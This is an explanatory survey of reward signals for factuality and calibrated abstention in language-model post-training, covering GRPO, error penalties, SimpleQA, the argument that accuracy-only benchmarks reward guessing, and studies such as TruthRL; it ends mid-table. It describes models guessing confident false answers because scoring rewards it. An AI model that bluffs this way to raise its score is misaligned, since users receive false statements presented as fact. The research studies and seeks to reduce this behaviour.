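# Reward signals for factuality and calibrated abstention in post-training

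## Rewards, hallucination and abstention: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards, namely fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

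Developers use reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following, mathematics and code, but it also affects what a model does when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question. If the reward penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", guessing can only help the score. With a very large penalty for wrong answers, the model may stop answering questions that it would have got right. Developers who use reward signals for factuality try to set these penalties so that a model makes fewer false statements and still answers what it can.

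### From a reward to a changed model

Suppose the prompt is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The model being trained, called the policy, writes eight responses. A grader compares each response with the reference answer, Michio Sugeno, and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then uses these eight scores to update the model's weights.

A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

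$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for responses with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much any single step can gain by moving a token's probability. PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect; the group average replaces it. Since the advantage depends entirely on a response's peers, practitioners often sample far more responses per prompt than under PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

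If two of the eight responses name Sugeno, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct responses each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six each get about −0.58. If one of those six is "I don't know" and the other five are invented names, the update penalizes "I don't know" as much as each invented name.

When all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant in its restatement of GRPO to stabilise the division. Only the relative spacing of the rewards matters, so adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

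Left to itself, this process can damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Most set-ups therefore add a KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood at the start. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the resulting objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

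Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty.

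The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model, so the anchor preserves style and content where they don't affect the reward. The anchor can be very weak when rewards differ. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for their larger model, so a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{1000}$. Real training stops far short of this optimum. Chen and colleagues, for instance, halted a run once a checkpoint had lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability.

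GRPO-style methods don't all use the same anchor. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaced its anchor, the reference model, with the latest policy.

### What counts as a hallucination, and what counts as an abstention

In November 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the question "What does PGGB stand for?" to three popular chatbots. One offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another an investment fund, the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted to being unsure. (One correct expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

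Hallucinations are plausible but false statements that a model presents as true. They lack factuality, which is agreement with verifiable facts about the world. Faithfulness, by contrast, is agreement with the text or instructions that the user supplied. A summary can be faithful to a document that is mistaken. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) adopts this distinction from an earlier survey. Chen and colleagues draw a similar line between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which conflict with the prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which are not verifiable from the training data.

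Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, most simply by writing "I don't know". The answer rate, or coverage, is the share of questions that a model answers. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* still calls hallucinations avoidable, because models can abstain.

Several other behaviours resemble abstention:

- A safety refusal withholds an answer because it could do harm. The model may well know the answer.
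- A hedge ("I think it was van Dijk, but I'm not sure") still gives an answer, and the answer can be wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme of correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple and does not handle phrases such as "I would guess".
- Leaving a doubtful detail out, such as a birth date in a biography, avoids a possible error without any notice to the reader, who cannot tell whether the model lacked the date or thought it unimportant.

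Omission matters most in long answers. A short factual question has one reference answer, so a grader can put each response into one of three categories. A biography may contain dozens of claims, some true, some false and some impossible to check, so it doesn't fit a single category. The meaning of "hallucination rate" therefore depends on the type of answer. For short questions, Chen and colleagues use it to mean the percentage answered wrongly. For long answers, they use it to mean the proportion of extracted claims that are false (one minus factual precision, the share that the evidence supports). A model can lower the first rate by abstaining more and the second by dropping its least reliable claims. The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly makes little sense.

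### When answering pays

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, where $L$ is the error penalty. If the probability of being correct is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-L) = p(1+L) - L$$

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering is therefore better only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Kalai and colleagues call $t$ the correctness threshold. The last column below shows what happens to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

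| Error penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score of answering at $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

With no penalty, any chance of success justifies a guess. At $L = 9$, one error cancels nine correct answers.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on character recognition by machine, attached weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the error and rejection rates. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives a version in which a correct decision has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $T_r$. The classifier should then decide only when its probability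 of being right exceeds $1 - T_r$. Subtracting the scores 1, 0 and $-L$ from 1 and dividing by $1+L$ converts them into these losses, with $T_r = 1/(1+L)$, so the threshold is again $L/(1+L)$.

Other reward values can create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues mostly give 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error, partly because this is easier to state in an open rubric (a question that spells out its own scoring). Terven and colleagues give $1-t$, 0 and $-t$. All of these schemes are shifted or rescaled versions of one another, so for a fixed $t$ standard GRPO computes the same advantages from each. In variants that subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the step size would still depend on the scale of the rewards.

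### Knowing the probability

Chow's rule requires $p$, but a model has only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. Terven and colleagues similarly point out that the scoring rule creates an incentive for a language model but cannot ensure that the model estimates its own chance of success accurately.

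Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being correct. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of being correct on each question in a set but is right on only 60% of them. With $L = 3$, its estimate is above the threshold of 0.75, so it answers and loses an average of 0.6 points per question. Abstaining would have been better, but the model's own estimate would not have revealed this.

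Good calibration does not make a model truthful, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has no calibration error if it always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence. A user who ignores the percentage still gets a false answer every time. Rewards based on stated confidence use proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for reporting the true probability. These rewards usually have to be combined with a separate reward for correct answers.

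### SimpleQA, and why one number is not enough

Much of the evidence on short factual questions comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 such questions built at OpenAI (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that should not change over time, and kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got it wrong. A second trainer then had to reach the same answer independently. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the finished questions are faulty.

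A language model grades each response as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A correct response fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, so naming the right footballer and adding that another may have scored too counts as an error. A response is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know" or advice to look the answer up. This grade only approximates abstention, because it is assigned regardless of why the answer is missing. The grader seems reliable on this material; Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two grades.

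Accuracy, error rate and answer rate can rank models differently on such a test. The table below gives invented results for two models on 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 42 | 38 |
| Wrong (error rate) | 54 | 12 |
| Abstained | 4 | 50 |
| Answer rate | 96% | 50% |
| Correct among questions answered | 44% | 76% |
| Total score at $L = 1$ | −12 | 26 |
| Total score at $L = 3$ | −120 | 2 |
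| Total score at $L = 9$ | −444 | −70 |

Model A has higher accuracy and a higher answer rate. Model B makes far fewer errors and scores higher at every positive penalty shown. At $L = 9$, both score below 0, the score of a model that abstains on every question. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who receives it, which accuracy alone does not measure.

Real models show the same pattern. When Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

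Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share correct among attempted questions, but warn that it still rewards some guessing. With $C$ correct answers and $A$ attempts on $N$ questions, the F-score is $2C/(N+A)$, so one more attempt raises it in expectation whenever the probability $p$ of being correct exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains by guessing whenever $p$ is above 20%, and the threshold is even lower for a weaker model. A fixed error penalty avoids this, but someone has to choose $L$.

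### Two cases that strain the definitions

The Great Wall of China is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon, though many people believe it is. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Terven and colleagues cite, illustrates how models reproduce such misconceptions. Suppose a model gives the false claim a probability of 95%. Its answer is a hallucination by the definition above, but the threshold rule favours answering even at $L = 9$. The error is in the estimate of $p$, and changing $L$ does not by itself correct it. Reinforcement learning could lower that estimate by penalising the answer, but only if some sampled response differs. If all eight responses repeat the myth, each earns −9, so every advantage is zero and the estimate does not change.

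The other case is a question with a false premise, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" She won only two, so any year is a hallucination. "I don't know" avoids that error but doesn't correct the premise. The most useful response says that there was no third prize, which is a kind of answer, though not to the question as worded. Terven and colleagues note that another benchmark, AbstentionBench, treats false premises as one of several reasons to withhold an answer. SimpleQA largely excludes such questions by requiring a single indisputable answer. In training, the reward for the correction depends on the grader. If the reference answer is "she never won a third", the correction earns 1. If the grader checks for a year and counts every other response as an abstention, the correction earns 0, the same as "I don't know", so the reward gives the model no reason to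 prefer the correction.

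## The argument that accuracy-only grading encourages hallucination

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that hallucinations persist partly because the field grades its models on accuracy. They first made the case in OpenAI's preprint of September 2025. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, which is the article by Kalai and colleagues already cited. The argument has four premises:

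1. Pretraining produces a model that makes false statements, even if its training text contains none.
2. When a test counts only correct answers, guessing never scores worse than "I don't know".
3. Most leading benchmarks count only correct answers.
4. Benchmark scores steer which models and methods developers adopt.

If all four claims are true, post-training starts from a model that makes errors, and developers who compete on benchmarks have a reason to let it keep guessing. The claims about pretraining and guessing have proofs, the claim about benchmarks rests on a small survey, and the claim about developers has the least evidence.

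### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

Generating valid sentences is at least as hard as judging whether a given sentence, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", is valid, because a generator has to avoid every invalid candidate. OpenAI's preprint turns this intuition into a bound by using the language model itself to classify sentences.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of plausible valid strings and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid strings. The classifier's test items are an even mixture of strings drawn from $p$ and errors drawn uniformly from $\mathcal{E}$. The classifier accepts a string as valid if the language model $\hat{p}$ gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of items that it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the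 language model generates an error. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the probabilities that $\hat{p}$ and $p$ give to the set of accepted strings.

The proof starts from the even mixture of test items, which makes twice the misclassification rate equal to the share of errors accepted plus the share of valid text rejected. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid text rejected is at most $\delta$ more than the total probability that the model gives to rejected strings. The valid strings among these contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ to that total, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest is the probability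 of generating a rejected error. Adding the two limits gives the bound.

When there are far more ways to be wrong than right and $\delta$ is small, the model's error rate is therefore at least about twice the misclassification rate. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave the accepted strings too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and renormalizing would lower the pretraining loss. $\delta$ equals the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that factor. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single probability threshold.

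A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated in this sense. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fits the training text very poorly and has a large $\delta$. The same is true of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and abstains on everything else. The theorem applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, and does not establish whether later training can remove the errors.

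Birthdays are the clearest case because nothing about a person's name predicts the date. A model that has never seen the date cannot tell it from the other 364. The preprint estimates how many such facts the training data missed using an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of the items in a sample occur exactly once, then items absent from the sample have a total probability of about 20%. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The number of dates that appeared once indicates how many others the model never saw, but the ones that appeared once aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

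The formal version defines the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, as the number of prompts that occur exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the number of wrong answers to the prompt that has the fewest. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates, a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the bound is about 18%. With only 10,000 examples the last term is about 0.9, so the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

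A matching construction shows that the bound is nearly tight. The construction is a model that memorizes every birthday in its training data. For a person it never saw, it abstains exactly as often as the training text abstains on that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is calibrated in the sense above, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate. Its abstentions reproduce how often writers say "I don't know", which has little to do with what the model has learned. Because writers rarely say this about a birthday, the model rarely abstains even when it has not seen the answer.

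The theorem assumes that each fact has one correct wording and that facts are independent. According to the preprint, more ways to phrase a fact should mean more errors. Related facts could reduce errors, since a death notice that gives an exact age narrows down the birthday.

Errors can also come from a model's limits rather than from missing facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" it would need comes too early in the sentence. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Larger models have such limits too. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", in each of ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

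### Guessing under binary grading

Under the threshold rule, when errors carry no penalty, guessing is better than abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right. The preprint adds a short proof that such a guess always exists under a binary grader, which scores every response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. Some answer must earn the point, and the list of possible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a positive chance of being right. The best guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when it is unlikely to be right.

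Guessing the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would earn about 2.7 points and produce about 997 false dates. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point whenever the search fails. The proof identifies the strategy that maximizes a test-taker's score, but whether a model adopts that strategy depends on how developers train it.

OpenAI's preprint surveys ten benchmarks to find out how common binary grading is. Eight come from two curated collections, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two are SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions.

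| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The correct multiple-choice option | None |
| BBH | The correct option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | A patch that passes the unit tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The correct option or an equivalent answer | None |
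| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench, the one exception, may favour guessing. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but its main metric is accuracy.

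Faulty answer keys add to the problem. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. A model that declines to answer an ambiguous or mislabelled question scores 0, while one that reproduces the key's mistake scores 1.

The survey supports the premise, but its list of ten benchmarks is small and dates from mid-2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. Giving no credit for abstaining also matters more on some tests than on others. A typical IFEval task is to write a summary of more than 300 words without commas. "I don't know" would be a strange response to that, so giving it no credit seems harmless. The argument is strongest for tests of factual knowledge, where a model may not know the answer and can say so.

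### From scores to developers' choices

The preprint uses the example of models that open too many replies with "Certainly" to explain why adding a good hallucination benchmark may not be enough. A single test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, but abstaining does. If a model abstains on a tenth of the questions in an accuracy test, and its guesses there would have been right 30% of the time, it loses three percentage points. It loses points in the same way on every other accuracy test, and one hallucination benchmark would have to outweigh all of those losses.

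OpenAI's announcement of the preprint includes a SimpleQA comparison from the GPT-5 system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities and risks). The last two rows below are computed from those figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Score per 100 questions at $L = 1$ | −4 | −51 |

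Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Its lead disappears at any error penalty above about 0.04. In the later run described in the previous section, the threshold is about 0.08. Even a small penalty for errors therefore reverses the accuracy ranking.

However, the comparison is weak evidence that accuracy leaderboards control what developers do. OpenAI released the newer model even though it abstained on half the questions and scored slightly lower on accuracy.

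The other evidence for the fourth premise is indirect. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI publishes results on many of the same tests. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain traction. This evidence shows what companies advertise, but not how they choose between versions of a model, which outsiders rarely see. The premise is plausible if it means that evaluations put pressure on developers, and the announcement concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

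### Open rubrics

The proposed remedy is to keep the existing benchmarks and change their instructions. An open rubric puts the threshold rule of the previous section into the question itself, with an instruction to answer only above a confidence of $t$ because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its own formula gives 3.)

India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams use or have used penalties for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Unlike earlier work on penalties for language models, OpenAI's preprint proposes stating the penalty in the prompt and applying it to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench instead of building another specialized test.

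Stating the penalty matters because a model that doesn't know it has to compromise. A model tuned for $L = 1$ answers too often on a test with $L = 9$, and one tuned for $L = 9$ abstains too often when $L = 1$. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do well on both tests by adjusting how often it abstains. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by repeating a test at several thresholds and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

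In a case study, Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of the rubric by scoring Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a consistency check, which withholds an answer when the model does not give it consistently. In one comparison, the check lowered plain accuracy ($L = 0$) from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised the open-rubric score at $L = 1$ from 0.46 to 0.55. If the responses were the same under both rubrics, the check removed about 19 errors and 10 correct answers per 100 questions.

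The case study recorded negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A model would not be expected to score below zero if it never answered, or if it answered only when its real chance of being correct exceeded the threshold. The models answered too often for the penalty, even though the prompt stated it. An open rubric can reveal this failure, but stating the rule evidently does not enable a model to follow it.

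### Benchmark scores and training rewards

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to update a model's weights, whereas benchmark scores don't change the weights but may help a developer choose between finished models, training methods or saved versions of one model. Ravikumar distinguishes between the training signal, the selection of models by their scores and companies' deployment decisions. Changing a leaderboard affects the selection of models, but it affects the training signal only where developers also train on the benchmark's material, as they do with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

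*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on correctness rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song used PPO to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and everything else earned 0. In every prompt, they instructed the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. All the problems in this basic run had solutions, so "I don't know" always earned 0.

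The researchers then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions. The first contained mathematical word problems, and the second contained factual questions from the SelfAware collection, such as "where are all aliens located?" For the third, they used OpenAI's o3-mini to edit competition problems, for instance by deleting a number that the solution requires. All four models abstained less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

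Shi and colleagues repeated the training after replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The table gives abstention rates after the basic training and this second version.

| Model | Word problems | SelfAware | Edited competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
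| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

The change modestly reduced accuracy on solvable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and stayed at 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The largest drop was 10 points, on a test of only 40 problems. Accuracy fell further with larger shares of unanswerable problems. At a 50% share, average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama. The smallest model barely learned to abstain on mathematics until the share reached 30%.

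This is good evidence that the reward matters, since the algorithm and the prompt instruction stayed the same between the two versions. However, the models were not very good at abstaining even before training, averaging between 0 and about 20%. The scoring also recognized only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model failed if it explained why a problem had no solution but put something else in the box.

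The SelfAware result is also weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues take the rise to 99% as a sign that the model learned to reason about the limits of its own knowledge. But all 1,032 questions they used are unanswerable, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Their tests of answerable questions might not have revealed this, because those questions are almost all mathematical. Recognizing an unanswerable question is also different from recognizing that one doesn't know the answer to an ordinary question.

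Ravikumar describes two further studies that point in the same direction. In AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets, fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, though across only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call unavailable tools, even though the training problems involved no tools.

Ravikumar argues that the reward teaches the model a general policy of always producing an answer. But Yin and colleagues found that the same failures also increased when a prompt change switched the model into step-by-step reasoning, with no reward involved. Some of the damage may therefore come from longer reasoning itself.

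Correctness-only rewards probably erode abstention, at least in small models trained on mathematics. This supports the general idea behind Kalai and colleagues' argument, but it does not show that public benchmarks caused anyone to choose those rewards. Mathematical answers are easy to check automatically, which is reason enough to train on them regardless of how leaderboards score answers. Ravikumar calls benchmark reform necessary, though not sufficient, for closing the gap in reliability. "Necessary" seems too strong, because changing the training data in this experiment recovered so much abstention without any change to leaderboards.

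### Objections to the remedy

Chatbot users almost never say how confident the model should be before it answers, so a model that performs well when the prompt says "mistakes lose 9 points" might still guess when someone simply asks for a birthday. OpenAI's preprint acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the practical harm of an error, which varies too much between users and applications to specify. It argues that an explicit confidence threshold makes the grading objective even if the number is arbitrary. A developer could also put a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that users don't normally see, with a high one for a medical service and a low one for a quiz. This solves the problem for products with a clear purpose, but somebody still has to choose the default for a general assistant, and good scores under stated thresholds don't guarantee good behaviour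 when no threshold is present.

Another complaint is that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained uses too few categories. "September 30" and "sometime in autumn" both answer a question about a birthday, but the vaguer answer is much more likely to be true. A model can also ask what the user meant, or give the part of the answer it is sure of. The preprint calls its own scheme "a false trichotomy" and defends it as an improvement on the false dichotomy of correct and wrong, which has no place for abstention.

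Behavioural calibration is a partial solution. The model should give the most useful response in which it is at least $t$ confident, so a higher threshold could change its answer from the exact date to the season. This works only if the grader gives credit for the season. For a biography, the preprint suggests counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural. Ravikumar restricts a similar proposal to questions with discrete answers, which seems the right scope.

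A penalty for wrong answers might only make a model abstain at random if the model cannot detect its own uncertainty. According to OpenAI's announcement, recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than answering correctly. For example, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Some evidence suggests that models have a usable signal of uncertainty. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, so in that case post-training weakened a signal the model already had.

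A model can also have the signal and fail to act on it. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, though the real date is in autumn. Comparing the three answers would have revealed the guessing, but it would not catch a myth that the model repeats every time.

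## Rewards that pay more for abstaining than for a wrong answer

Developers can also use an open rubric's scores as a training reward. How often the trained model abstains then depends on how the reward for "I don't know" compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

### Three ways to score a short answer

Let a correct answer earn $r_c$, an abstention $r_a$ and a wrong answer $r_w$. An ideal learner, which knows its probability $p$ of being correct and maximizes its expected reward, answers when

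$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

The right-hand side is the position of the abstention reward on the scale from wrong (0) to correct (1).

| Scheme | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Ideal learner answers when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, abstention counted as wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | $p > 0$ |
| Binary, abstention counted as acceptable | 1 | 1 | 0 | never better than abstaining |
| Ternary, error penalty $L$ | 1 | 0 | $-L$ | $p > L/(1+L)$ |
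| Ternary, abstention credit $t$ | 1 | $t$ | 0 | $p > t$ |
| Ternary, adjustable abstention reward $r$ | 1 | $r$ | −1 | $p > (1+r)/2$ |

If a reward counts abstentions as acceptable, a model that always abstains gets the maximum reward. This is the case with the binary reward that Chen and colleagues use for whole responses, where only the KL penalty discourages the model from always abstaining.

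The ternary schemes differ only by a shift and a rescaling. Subtracting $t$ from each reward in $(1, t, 0)$ gives $(1-t, 0, -t)$, and dividing by $1-t$ gives $(1, 0, -t/(1-t)) = (1, 0, -L)$. Standard GRPO therefore computes identical advantages from both, as long as nothing else enters the reward. A fixed bonus for correct formatting, for example, would have more influence in the scheme with the smaller range of rewards.

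### Eight responses to one question

The table shows two groups of eight responses under the reward +1, 0, −1.

| | 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Abstention's reward minus the mean | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Advantage of a correct answer | +1.51 | +0.71 |
| Advantage of an abstention | +0.30 | −0.71 |
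| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.90 | −2.12 |

The same abstention gains probability in the first group and loses it in the second. In a group with $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers, abstentions gain probability when $c < Lw$, or equivalently when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below $t$. This share is a rough estimate of $p$. In the second group, five of six attempts are correct, so abstentions lose probability at $L = 1$. At $L = 9$, the mean reward would be −0.5 and abstentions would gain probability.

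The size of the penalty has no effect when a group contains only two of the three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstain). With four wrong answers and four abstentions, the wrong answers have an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1 whether $L$ is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups with all three outcomes were rare in training and became rarer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where a model abstains so often that a group seldom contains more than one answer. In a group of eight with only one answer, that answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, at any $L$. Answering therefore has a positive average advantage whenever $p$ is above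 0.5, even if the developer set $L = 9$ to get a threshold of 0.9.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared binary and ternary rewards on factual questions. They used GRPO to train two open models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the question-answering benchmark CRAG. They then tested the models on CRAG and three benchmarks not used in training: Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The prompt always allowed "I don't know", and a larger Llama model judged the answers against reference answers.

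The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The ternary reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so $L = 1$ and $t = 0.5$. The table gives percentages averaged over the four benchmarks. The last two columns are computed from the first two.

| Model and setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answered |
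|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no retrieval | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38 |
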